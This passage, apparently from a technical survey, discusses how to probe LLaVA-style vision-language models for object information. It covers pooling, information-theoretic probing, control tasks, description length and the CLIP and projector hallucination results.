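which is one quarter of the ratio in a single fork patch. If the single-patch ratio were 4 and the noise followed a normal distribution, a probe on one fork patch could be right 98% of the time, and a probe on the mean only 69%. Both stages of this comparison contain the same information about the fork.

For an object on $k$ of $N$ tokens, the ratio changes by a factor of $k/\sqrt{N}$:

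| Patches showing the object | Share of the image | Ratio after pooling, relative to one patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.25 |
| 24 | 4.2% | 1 |
| 29 | 5% | 1.2 |
| 144 | 25% | 6 |

Mean pooling is therefore harmless, or even helpful, for the objects in POPEv2, which cover 5% to 25% of the image. For a distant fork, pooling might cause a low score. If the fork's location were known, averaging only its six patches would give a ratio of $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times the single-patch value, nearly ten times the ratio from averaging the whole image.

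Max pooling over patch scores helps only when the signal is strong. The largest of 576 independent noise values is about $3.1\sigma$ on average. If a fork raises the scores of its six patches by $\delta = \sigma$, the highest score in the image usually still comes from a background patch. If $\delta = 5\sigma$, the highest fork-patch score is about $6.3\sigma$ on average, so the maximum separates images with a fork from those without one well.

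Real encoders break the independence assumption in two ways. Attention spreads information about the fork to other patches, which increases $k$ and makes the mean better than the formula predicts. But patches also share noise, for example from the photograph's lighting, and averaging doesn't remove it. A correlation of just 0.01 between patches would lower the pooled ratio in the example from 0.25 to about 0.10. The 0.25 is an illustration, not an estimate for LLaVA.

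The formula also shows why comparing 576 tokens with 32 is risky. The factor is $1/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.18$ if a Q-Former puts the evidence for a fork in one of its 32 output vectors, and 1.06 if it spreads the evidence over six. The number of patches the fork covers doesn't determine how many vectors hold the evidence, because each query vector can gather information from the whole image. A gap between the two kinds of projector might therefore come from how they distribute evidence over tokens. Within one model, accuracy on the mean can also fall without any loss of information if a language-model layer concentrates evidence in fewer tokens. Running a second kind of pooling at every stage helps to detect this.

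### A bench that was not there

Per-patch probes can also show where in an image the evidence for a hallucinated object seems to lie. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a linear probe to every token of a LLaVA conversation about a photograph of a skateboarder. LLaVA's description mentioned two benches, but the photograph had none. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the image tokens, as well as around the point where LLaVA wrote "benches". Tan and colleagues suggest that the error may begin when the model processes the image.

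Causal masking supports part of this interpretation. The image tokens come before the description, so the high probability at those tokens can't be an after-effect of the word "benches".

The training labels make the result harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues had LLaVA describe every object in a set of COCO photographs, then used a rule-based method to record which classes each description mentioned. They used these mentions as labels whether or not the objects were present, so the probe learned to predict what LLaVA would say. Skateparks often have benches, so the probe could have learned that LLaVA tends to mention benches in photographs of skateboarders, without detecting any sign of a bench in the vectors.

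Every token in a conversation also received the same label. If a description mentioned a bench, training pushed the probe to predict "bench" even at patches of sky, so a high value at one patch doesn't mean that the model represents a bench there. The probe's input concatenated the embedding before layer 1 with the activations of all layers, or 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers per token in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Because the input combines all layers, the probe can't show whether the evidence came from the encoder or arose in the language model.

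Tan and colleagues present this analysis for a single photograph. They don't report how many photographs they trained on or whether this one was among them. If it was, its label for "bench" was positive and the probe may have memorised it. With 80 classes, the probe produces 46,080 probabilities for the image tokens of one photograph, and some will be high by chance. A stronger test would train the probe on verified presence labels and compare many photographs in which LLaVA invented a bench with similar ones in which it correctly mentioned none.

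### Scale, width and the choice of layers

Activations differ in scale between stages, and some coordinates are much larger than others. The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate at each stage by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the training images. This doesn't change which classifiers a linear probe can represent, but it does affect a probe trained with a penalty on large weights or for a fixed number of steps. Without standardising, such a probe might do worse at one stage merely because of the scale of the activations.

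For models of Vicuna's type, Hugging Face's library returns 33 sets of language-model activations: the input embeddings, followed by the output of each layer. Only the last set has passed through the final normalisation, so the software can introduce a difference between it and the others. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) introduces VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts activations from many vision-language models through one interface, including those before normalisation.

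The wider vectors after the encoder also give the later probes more weights, and so more capacity to memorise.

Probing only a few layers can miss important changes between them. Li, Zhou and colleagues probed layers 1, 16 and 32, and Kogilathota and colleagues probed five evenly spread layers (1, 8, 16, 24 and 32 in a 32-layer model). If image information moves to the text tokens by about layer 12, as the experiment on LLaVA-NeXT suggests, the first design has no measurement during the move and the second has one. Yu and Lee trained a probe at each of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, which takes little more computation because a single run of the model produces the activations for every layer.

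Comparing more layers also makes it more likely that the best score is partly luck. If 32 layers were equally informative and each measured accuracy had an independent standard error of one percentage point, the highest would overstate that layer's true accuracy by about two points on average. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but the researcher should still choose the layer on validation images and report its accuracy on the test set.

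### A minimal extraction recipe

For the fork probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the procedure could be:

1. Write one question, "Is there a fork in the image?", and use it with every photograph, placing the image first.
2. Run the frozen model once per photograph without generating an answer. Record the encoder's layer 23, the projector output and all 32 language-model layers.
3. Find the 576 image tokens by position, and separate the text tokens after the image from the fixed opening before it.
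4. At each language-model layer, save the mean of the image tokens, the vector at the word "fork" and the vector at the final token. At the encoder and projector, save the mean of the patch vectors.
5. Keep all 576 vectors for a few hundred photographs with small forks, and use them to test other kinds of pooling.
6. Run one photograph with two different questions. The image-token activations should match up to rounding error at every layer. If they don't, the positions from step 3 are probably wrong.
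7. Standardise each stage with statistics from the training photographs only.
8. Train the same kind of probe on each saved vector and plot the image-token, object-name and final-token results as separate curves.

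## Choosing the probe and judging its capacity

The choice of classifier to train on the saved activations can change the shape of the accuracy curve across stages. On the same activations, a linear probe may show a drop at the projector where a small neural network shows none. A probe with too many weights for its training set may also show a drop that would disappear with a few thousand more training photographs.

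### The data-processing inequality

Let $Y$ be 1 if a photograph $X$ shows a fork and 0 if it doesn't. If half of the photographs show a fork, the entropy $H(Y)$, which measures how uncertain $Y$ is before anyone looks, is 1 bit. The mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that looking at $X$ removes:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Write $E$ for the complete encoder output, $P$ for the complete projector output and $L_1, \dots, L_{32}$ for all the activations at each language-model layer. The data-processing inequality then gives

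$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;P) \ge I(Y;L_1) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;L_{32})$$

The language model also receives the question, but the question is the same for every photograph, so it adds no information about any of them.

The inequality allows for losses, but there may not be any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a sequence of vectors. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to photographs, because two different photographs almost never produce identical values for all 589,824 numbers in LLaVA's encoder output, or identical projector outputs. The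 argument ignores rounding, but taken literally it means that every inequality in the chain is an equality and no stage loses information about the fork.

Measured curves do fall, and sometimes rise. What differs between stages must mostly be how hard the information is to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a codebreaking example. By the standard definition, an intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone with an ordinary computer it is close to useless. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers, such as all linear probes:

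$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ assigns to the correct label given $X$. The first line is the average log loss of the best classifier in the family. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same loss without any input, which is 1 bit if half of the photographs show a fork. Subtracting the first from the second gives the usable information, a measure that Jing and colleagues later applied to LLaVA's projector. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible classifier, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family, it can increase as the model processes its input, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful to an ordinary reader.

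The earlier example shows how much two probe families can differ. In it, a stage has two numbers that match if and only if a dog is present, which is the XOR problem with the labels swapped. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) describes XOR as the simplest function of two variables that a single linear unit can't compute.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Dog | Linear probe's score | Size of $x_1 + x_2$ |
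|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | $b + w_1 + w_2$ | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | $b - w_1 - w_2$ | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | $b + w_1 - w_2$ | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | no | $b - w_1 + w_2$ | 0 |

The linear probe's two scores for "yes" average to the offset $b$, as do its two scores for "no". Log loss is convex, so spreading scores around their average can only raise the mean loss. The loss is therefore lowest when both weights and the offset are zero. The probe then gives every image a 50% chance of containing a dog. Its loss is 1 bit per image, the same as for a classifier with no access to the image, so its usable information is zero.

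A network with two hidden units can compute $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$ and add them, which gives the last column of the table. If it then subtracts 1 and multiplies by 5, the score is +5 with a dog and −5 without one. It then gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, so the loss is 0.01 bits and the usable information is 0.99 bits. A larger multiplier brings the usable information arbitrarily close to 1 bit.

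Suppose the next layer of the model computes those two hidden units itself. A linear probe on that layer recovers almost the full bit, so the linear probe's curve rises from zero to nearly one bit between the two layers, even though both contain the same information.

Accuracy gives a less extreme picture, because a linear probe can get three of the four cases right with a rule such as "present if $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1". Log loss also penalises confident mistakes, and the added loss on the one case this rule gets wrong cancels the reduction on the other three. A researcher should report both scores and avoid comparing accuracy at one stage with log loss at another.

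Pooling can make the curve rise even for an unrestricted probe. Suppose an image has two patches with one number each. The numbers are +1 and −1 if the image contains a fork, and both are 0 if it doesn't. The mean is 0 either way, so no probe can detect the fork from it. If the model then replaces negative values with 0, the means become 0.5 and 0, and any probe can tell them apart. LLaVA's projector similarly applies a non-linear function to each patch vector before the researcher averages its output. Evidence that is present in the mean at one stage can also cancel out at the next.

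### The dispute over simple and strong probes

Most of the argument about which probe to use comes from research on language, where the standard task is to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a good score reflected the vectors or merely the probe's ability to learn. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

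$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were as follows.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One very small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

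The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang prefer linear probes or networks with far fewer hidden units than researchers normally use. They also found that dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did little for selectivity, while a penalty on large weights could improve it.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, and that the probe uses them as a shortcut. A fork probe might use scenes as a shortcut in the same way. If scenes are easier to recognise from the encoder's output than from the projector's, the encoder probe could score higher even if the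 encoder's output contains no better evidence of forks.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the premise. Any probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, because the loss of a real probe can't be below the true remaining uncertainty:

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid R)$$

Here $R$ is the representation and $H_q$ is the average log loss of probe $q$. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound, however complex it is. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer, and no reason to penalise memorisation. For forks, they would advise training large networks of several shapes at each stage and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss.

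Pimentel and colleagues discuss two problems with this advice. Perfect probes would give the same result at every stage whose activations are distinct for each input, so they would measure the photographs and not the model. Real probes fall short of perfect by different amounts. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, yet the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this apparent violation of the data-processing inequality to training sets that were too small for the probes. They conclude that the field should work out how to measure ease of extraction, which is close to what their opponents wanted.

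The two camps may also differ less in practice than in principle. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared Hewitt and Liang's control tasks with the baseline that Pimentel and colleagues proposed. They found that the two methods' errors differ only by irrelevant terms, and that the methods mostly favour the same probes in experiments. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, and questions the control task's assumption that a representation can't hold the information for a random task. A word's vector identifies the word, so it contains the information needed to look up a random tag.

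For vision-language models, the better probe depends on which part of the model receives the activations next. A linear probe suits the final token at layer 32, which goes to the linear LM head, while a strong probe is more relevant at the projector output, which goes to 32 non-linear layers.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing between simple and strong probes by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A good probe reduces the bits needed for the labels, but the recipient needs the probe too, which adds to the total.

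In the version that is easier to run, the online code, they never send the probe. Alice sends the first block of labels at 1 bit each. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With yes-or-no labels and block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

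where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A stage from which the probe learns quickly has a short code.

The losses in this example for 6,125 photographs are invented. By the last block, the two stages look identical.

| Photographs in the block | Stage A, bits per label | Stage B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
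| 201–400 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 401–800 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 3,201–6,125 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1,551 bits | 2,190 bits |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 6,125 bits. Stage B's code is 41% longer than stage A's because the probe needs many more examples to learn the fork signal at stage B.

Voita and Titov's results favour this measure over accuracy. On ELMo's word embeddings, the large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers changed with the random seed, but their ranking by code length did not. A variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied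 Explanations* (2026) reports earlier findings that the variational code is often a much looser estimate, so the online code is probably the safer choice.

Code length still depends on the probe family. If a linear probe can't represent the relationship, as in the XOR example, its code stays at 1 bit per label. Measuring code length replaces a search over settings within a family, but the researcher has to measure it for more than one family.

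### A control task for photographs

Random tags work as a control for language because words recur, so a probe can memorise in training that "run" has tag 17 and use this in testing. Photographs don't recur, so if each one gets its own random label, nothing learned in training helps on new photographs. The control score is then about 50% even for a very large network that has memorised the whole training set.

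Chandhok and colleagues ran a control with shuffled labels on LLaVA-NeXT. With 15 object classes, the probes scored 10.4% at the encoder, 10.6% at the projector and 15.5% on the language model's output. With four spatial relations, where chance is 25%, they scored between 22.5% and 25.4%. The researchers take these low scores as support for their probes. But they trained the object probes on 2,100 photographs, and a linear probe on 4,096 features can fit almost any labelling of that many photographs. The low scores must therefore come from held-out photographs, where any probe trained on shuffled labels would score near chance, so we can learn little about memorisation from this control.

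One alternative is to measure how well the probe fits random labels on its own training photographs. Another is to assign random labels by a feature that recurs, such as scene type. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two control designs that carry over well. Its probes predict whether a patching experiment on a model's hidden state will succeed, and success is more common at early positions in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

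For forks, the first design would randomly assign "present" or "absent" to each type of scene. A high score would show that the probe can recognise scenes and store a label for each. The second would shuffle the fork labels among dining scenes, and separately among all other scenes. The labels in dining scenes would still be mostly "present", so with the scene shares from the earlier example, a probe that recognises only the scene would again score 85%. A fork probe that scores 95% would therefore have a selectivity of 10 points, compared with 45 points if it were measured against chance.

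*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats its shuffled control ten times and averages the results. For tasks that predict a number, it also reports the share of the control's error that the real probe removes. The same calculation for the fork probe gives $1 - 5/15$, or about two thirds.

### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

A theorem by Thomas Cover from 1965 makes it possible to work out how much more a linear probe can memorise from the wider vectors after the encoder. Take $p$ training photographs, a vector of $n$ numbers for each, and a probe with an offset. If the vectors are in general position (roughly, no accidental alignments), the share of all possible yes-or-no labellings that the probe can fit perfectly is

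$$F = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{p-1}{k}$$

This is the chance of getting at most $n$ heads in $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives the formula for a probe without an offset and shows that the share is exactly one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions. For large $n$, the share drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range around that ratio.

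Li, Zhou and colleagues had 7,000 photographs. Training on seven eighths of that number would use 6,125. In 6,124 tosses of a fair coin, one fewer than the number of training photographs, the expected number of heads is 3,062, with a standard deviation of 39.

| Stage | Numbers per vector | Limit (photographs) | Can the probe fit 6,125 random labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1,024 | about 2,048 | Practically never: 1,024 heads is 52 standard deviations below the mean |
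| Projector and language model | 4,096 | about 8,192 | Practically always: 4,096 heads is 26 standard deviations above the mean |

The answer for the encoder holds without assuming general position, because the count of separable labellings is an upper limit for any set of points, as *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) shows. The answer for the projector does need the assumption, because *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that without general position there are fewer separable labellings than the formula gives. If a projector were a single matrix multiplication, its 4,096-dimensional outputs would all lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions (1,025 with an offset), and the limit would stay at about 2,048. LLaVA-1.5's projector has a non-linear step, so its outputs are unlikely to lie exactly in such a subspace. They may still lie close to one, though, and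 then fitting random labels takes very large weights, which a penalty on weights rules out.

This makes it hard to compare the encoder and projector probes fairly, because some training labels are wrong, as in any photograph collection. An unpenalised probe on the encoder can't fit all the wrong labels, so it follows the majority. On the projector, the probe can fit every wrong label exactly, which will probably lower its accuracy on new photographs. That drop could be mistaken for a loss of information in the projector. Training accuracy can't reveal the problem, because it reaches 100% on the projector whether or not the probe has learned to detect forks.

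One remedy is to compress each projector vector to 1,024 numbers, for example with principal component analysis fitted on the training photographs, though this can discard a weak fork signal. Another is to train the projector probe on four times as many photographs (24,500), which restores the ratio of photographs to numbers. The easiest is to tune the weight penalty separately at each stage.

Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample, but their bound is too loose to help here. With 6,125 photographs, 90% confidence and a probe that never gives a label a probability below 1%, the sampling term alone is about 0.42 bits out of a possible 1. Another term, which depends on the complexity of the probe family, adds to that. Held-out photographs give a much more precise estimate.

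### Running the comparison

*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity when they report only one, so it recommends showing the trade-off between them. For the fork probe, that could mean comparing a linear probe with networks of 10 and 1,000 hidden units. At the projector, the largest network has about 4.1 million weights, so it needs a penalty even more than the linear probe does.

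The researcher chooses the penalty on validation photographs, separately for each stage and probe family, and then trains the control probe with the same penalty. If the penalty were chosen again for the control, the comparison would be between two probes of different capacity. The test photographs are not used in any of these steps.

Retraining each probe on 100, 200, 400 photographs and so on up to 6,125 produces both its learning curve and its online code. If the encoder curve has levelled off while the projector curve is still climbing, the gap between them depends on the size of the training set, and the researcher should report this.

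Network probes also need several random seeds, perhaps five. A linear probe with a weight penalty reaches the same solution from every seed if it is trained to convergence, so the researcher should draw different training sets for it instead.

The test set also adds uncertainty, and the size of that uncertainty depends on whether both probes are tested on the same photographs. Suppose an encoder probe scores 95% and a projector probe 93%, each on 1,000 photographs. If the two sets of photographs are independent, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference is about −0.1 to 4.1 points. If both probes are tested on the same photographs, and only the encoder probe is right on 30 and only the projector probe on 10, the interval is about 0.8 to 3.2 points, and the drop is probably real. With counterfactual images, the researcher should resample whole pairs, since the two versions of a photograph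 aren't independent.

The same check applies to published curves. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy at the image tokens fell from 100% to 94.92% across the language model's layers. On 177 test photographs, that is nine errors, and the interval around the lower score runs from about 91% to 97%. If each of the nine photographs were equally likely to change in either direction, all nine would change in the same direction only about once in 256 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall.

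### Reading rising and falling curves

A failed probe can't prove that information is gone, since a better probe might find it, but a successful probe at a later stage does prove that earlier stages contained the information. Suppose the best probes score 96% at the encoder, 88% at the projector, 94% at layer 8 and 90% at layer 32. Running the projector output through the first eight layers and then applying the layer-8 probe classifies it with about 94% accuracy, so the 88% reflects a weakness of the projector probe or its pooling. Applying the same reasoning to every stage gives minimum achievable accuracies of 96%, 94%, 94% and 90%. These minimums apply to all the tokens at a stage together, and they are subject to the sampling error of the probe scores they come from.

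The table gives the most likely reading when a score changes from one stage to the next.

| Linear probe | Strong probe | Further evidence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Level | The linear probe's code gets longer | The information is still there but harder to read linearly |
| Falls | Falls | The gap shrinks with more training photographs | The probes need more data at the later stage |
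| Falls | Falls | A later stage scores higher again | Nothing is lost up to that score; the probe or the pooling missed it |
| Falls | Falls | The gap persists with more data and other pooling, and no later stage recovers | True loss is the best explanation |
| Rises | Level | The linear probe's code gets shorter | The model has recoded the information in a more linear form |
| Rises | Rises | The probe reads a pooled vector | The evidence has moved between tokens or stopped cancelling in the average |
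| Rises | Rises | The probe reads every token | The earlier probe was too weak or had too little data |

Only the fourth row supports a claim that information has disappeared, and counterfactual pairs can strengthen that claim. If removing the fork from a photograph changes the encoder output but leaves the projector output the same up to rounding, no later layer can recover whether the fork was there. A small change in the projector output is harder to interpret, because the patch or inpainting used to remove the fork also changes the image in unrelated ways.

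## LLaVA-style models: from the vision encoder through the projector

Two groups have tested LLaVA's CLIP encoder on POPE's random version, and both got about 83%. Jing and colleagues concluded that the encoder itself hallucinates, while *NoLan* concluded that it detects objects even when the full model gets them wrong. Neither group trained a probe, and they calculated their percentages with different denominators.

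### Two tests that scored 83%

Both tests use CLIP for its original purpose, matching images with text. Its image encoder turns a photograph into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for a sentence. The cosine similarity of the two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) should be high if the sentence describes the photograph.

Jing and colleagues filled the template "There is a/an {object} in the image" with one object that was in the photograph and one that wasn't. CLIP scored 83.33% with random negatives, 87.30% with popular ones and 86.00% with adversarial ones. In their one published example, the sentence about a bird got a probability of 0.1848 and the one about a bed, which was absent, got 0.8154. The two probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, so CLIP was apparently choosing between the two sentences, and guessing would score 50%.

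A choice between two sentences is easier than a yes-or-no question, because it needs no threshold. Let $d$ be the gap between the average scores of present and absent objects, in standard deviations. If the scores are independent and normally distributed,

$$p_{\text{choice}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad p_{\text{yes/no}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 83.33% on the choice gives $d \approx 1.37$, which corresponds to only about 75% on yes-or-no questions. The format isn't certain, however. The three percentages fit a test of 3,000 items but not the 1,500 pairs that one version of POPE can supply.

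*NoLan* compared the photograph with "A photo of a [object]", and only on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. The accuracy was 83.01%, the precision (the share of "present" verdicts that were right) 83.71% and the recall (the share of present objects found) 98.33%. These three numbers are enough to work out how many of the objects were really there. If $A$, $P$ and $R$ are the accuracy, precision and recall, the share $\pi$ of questions about present objects is

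$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{1 - 2R + R/P} = \frac{0.170}{0.208} \approx 0.82$$

Per 100 questions, CLIP's verdicts were therefore roughly these:

| | CLIP: present | CLIP: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 80.3 | 1.4 |
| Object absent | 15.6 | 2.7 |

A classifier that always answers "present" would score about 82% on this set, so CLIP beat it by little more than one point. LLaVA overlooked a present object in 82% of the sample and hallucinated an absent one in only the other 18%. CLIP made the same mistake as LLaVA on about 85% of these hallucinations.

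LLaVA's overall scores in the same paper support this calculation. Its accuracy of 83.29% and F1 of 81.33% on balanced questions imply that it missed about 27% of present objects and said that about 6% of absent ones were present, so about 81% of its errors were misses.

That mix of errors partly depends on how the answers were generated. *NoLan*'s baseline samples LLaVA's answers in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, sampling produces "no" three times in ten, so some of the apparent failures may come from sampling. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which nearly always picks the likelier answer. Their LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 89.0% on POPE's random version, with errors split about evenly between missed objects and invented ones.

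We can conclude little about the encoder from *NoLan*'s 83%. It doesn't show that CLIP fails either, since CLIP classified 96% of the sample as "present" and a higher threshold might have separated the cases better.

*NoLan* also argues that LLaVA's output depends less on the image when the answer is wrong. The divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the image was 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. *NoLan* attributes this difference to the language model's prior expectations. But a weak signal from the encoder would have the same effect, because an image that provides little evidence about the object will not change the answer much.

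### Why a trained probe can find more than text matching

Matching a photograph against a fixed sentence is also a linear classifier. Let $v$ be the photograph's embedding and $t_c$ the sentence's embedding for class $c$, both scaled to length 1. The text-matching test and a linear probe on the same embedding answer "present" when

$$t_c \cdot v > \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_c \cdot v + b_c > 0$$

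respectively. Text matching takes its weights from the text encoder, whereas the probe learns its own from labelled photographs. With enough of those, the probe should do at least as well.

The threshold alone can make a large difference. Suppose the similarity with "A photo of a dog" averages 0.27 for photographs with a dog and 0.22 for those without, while for forks the averages are 0.21 and 0.17. A single threshold of 0.19 for all classes works fairly well for forks, but it labels nearly every photograph without a dog as having one. A separate probe for each class avoids this problem by learning its own offset $b_c$. A forced choice between two objects needs no threshold but is still biased, because the dog sentence would still tend to score higher than the fork sentence.

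The two methods also usually read different activations. Text matching uses CLIP's final class-token embedding, whereas LLaVA's projector receives only the patch vectors. Jing and colleagues point out that CLIP learned from brief, noisy captions that were easy to tell apart, so its training may have done little to make it encode fine detail. The final embedding seems most likely to lack such detail, because CLIP's training compares that vector with the caption. A small fork could be missing from it and still be detectable in the patch vectors.

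Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, show how much the text compared with an image can affect CLIP's accuracy. They used OHD-Caps, a benchmark in which CLIP must pick the caption without hallucinated objects from several candidates. The usual method compares the image with the whole caption. They also compared it with each noun separately and averaged all the similarities. This raised accuracy on COCO images from 22.6% to 62.2% without changing the image embeddings.

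This gain may not be as large for object presence, because the sentences in presence tests already contain just one noun. Fine-tuning CLIP on the benchmark raised accuracy to 84.0%, but it changed both the image and text encoders, so the original image embeddings may not support that accuracy.

Oh and Hwang also trained a LLaVA projector on data filtered with their method, and POPE accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.5%. This is weaker evidence because guessing gives 50%, and the four other filtering levels they tried gave between 50.1% and 51.8%.

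The best evidence that text matching underestimates the encoder comes from Jing and colleagues' results. LLaVA-13B scored 91.33% with random negatives, eight points more than CLIP. They suggest that LLaVA's training reduced the hallucination caused by CLIP. But the language model receives the photograph only as patch vectors, so those vectors must already have contained the evidence for its correct answers, apart from what LLaVA could guess from the question. The comparison is less clear for LLaVA-7B, which scored 87.42% with random negatives but slightly below CLIP with popular and adversarial ones.

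Jing and colleagues also tested the language model from LLaVA-7B on POPE's questions, replacing each photograph with a written list of the objects in it. The model scored 100% on the random and popular versions and 99.67% on the adversarial one. They concluded by elimination that most hallucinations come from the encoder or the projector.

However, both the list and POPE's labels come from COCO's annotations, so the prompt contained the answer. A language model could find the word "fork" in a list perfectly and still fail at the much harder task of finding evidence of a fork in 576 vectors. The result also doesn't extend beyond objects. When the text described attributes and relations, the same model scored 68.29% on attributes and 63.2% on relations, compared with 64.67% and 67.57% for LLaVA-7B with the photographs.

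### Probes before and after the projector

For the projector, Jing and colleagues did train linear probes. They compared the encoder's output with the projector's output on three image-classification datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Before projector (%) | After projector (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.27 | 96.15 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81.78 | 81.02 | −0.76 |
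| ImageNet | 1,000 | 71.97 | 70.83 | −1.14 |

The paper concludes that the projector preserves visual features well. Its text says the experiment used LLaVA-7B, but the table is labelled LLaVA-13B, so it isn't clear which model's projector was measured. The paper defines information loss as a difference in usable information, which depends on the probes' log loss, but the table reports accuracy.

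The drops are small. The 0.12-point drop on CIFAR-10 is well within the noise for the standard test set of 10,000 images. The ImageNet drop is probably real if it was measured on the standard 50,000 validation images. It might mean that detail was lost, or only that it became harder for a linear probe to read.

Classifying images in these datasets is easier than detecting whether an object is present. A CIFAR or ImageNet photograph usually has one main object, which often fills much of the frame, and the probe picks its class from a list. The probe is never tested on whether an object is absent, such as a fork from a dinner table. Mean pooling also preserves information about objects that large, but may lose it for an object that covers six patches. The result is therefore good evidence that LLaVA's projector preserves the identity of large objects, but weak evidence about small ones.

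*Anchored, Not Graded* also probed LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after the projector, but for geometry. It used images of synthetic surfaces covered in dots and trained its probes on mean-pooled tokens. In all four models tested, the projector's output retained at least 95% of the peak score from the encoder's later layers. A linear probe on LLaVA's projector output predicted slant on held-out images with an $R^2$ of 0.890, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The probe had 2,000 training images for 4,096 features, so the extra width did little harm. However, slant is a property of the whole image, so mean-pooling can't obscure it.

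Jing and colleagues blame the projector for a different fault, failing to align images with text. They measured cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.06 between projected image features and the embeddings of matching captions. But the image features don't have to be similar to caption embeddings, because the language model's attention and other weights were trained on LLaVA's image tokens and can learn to use them as they are.

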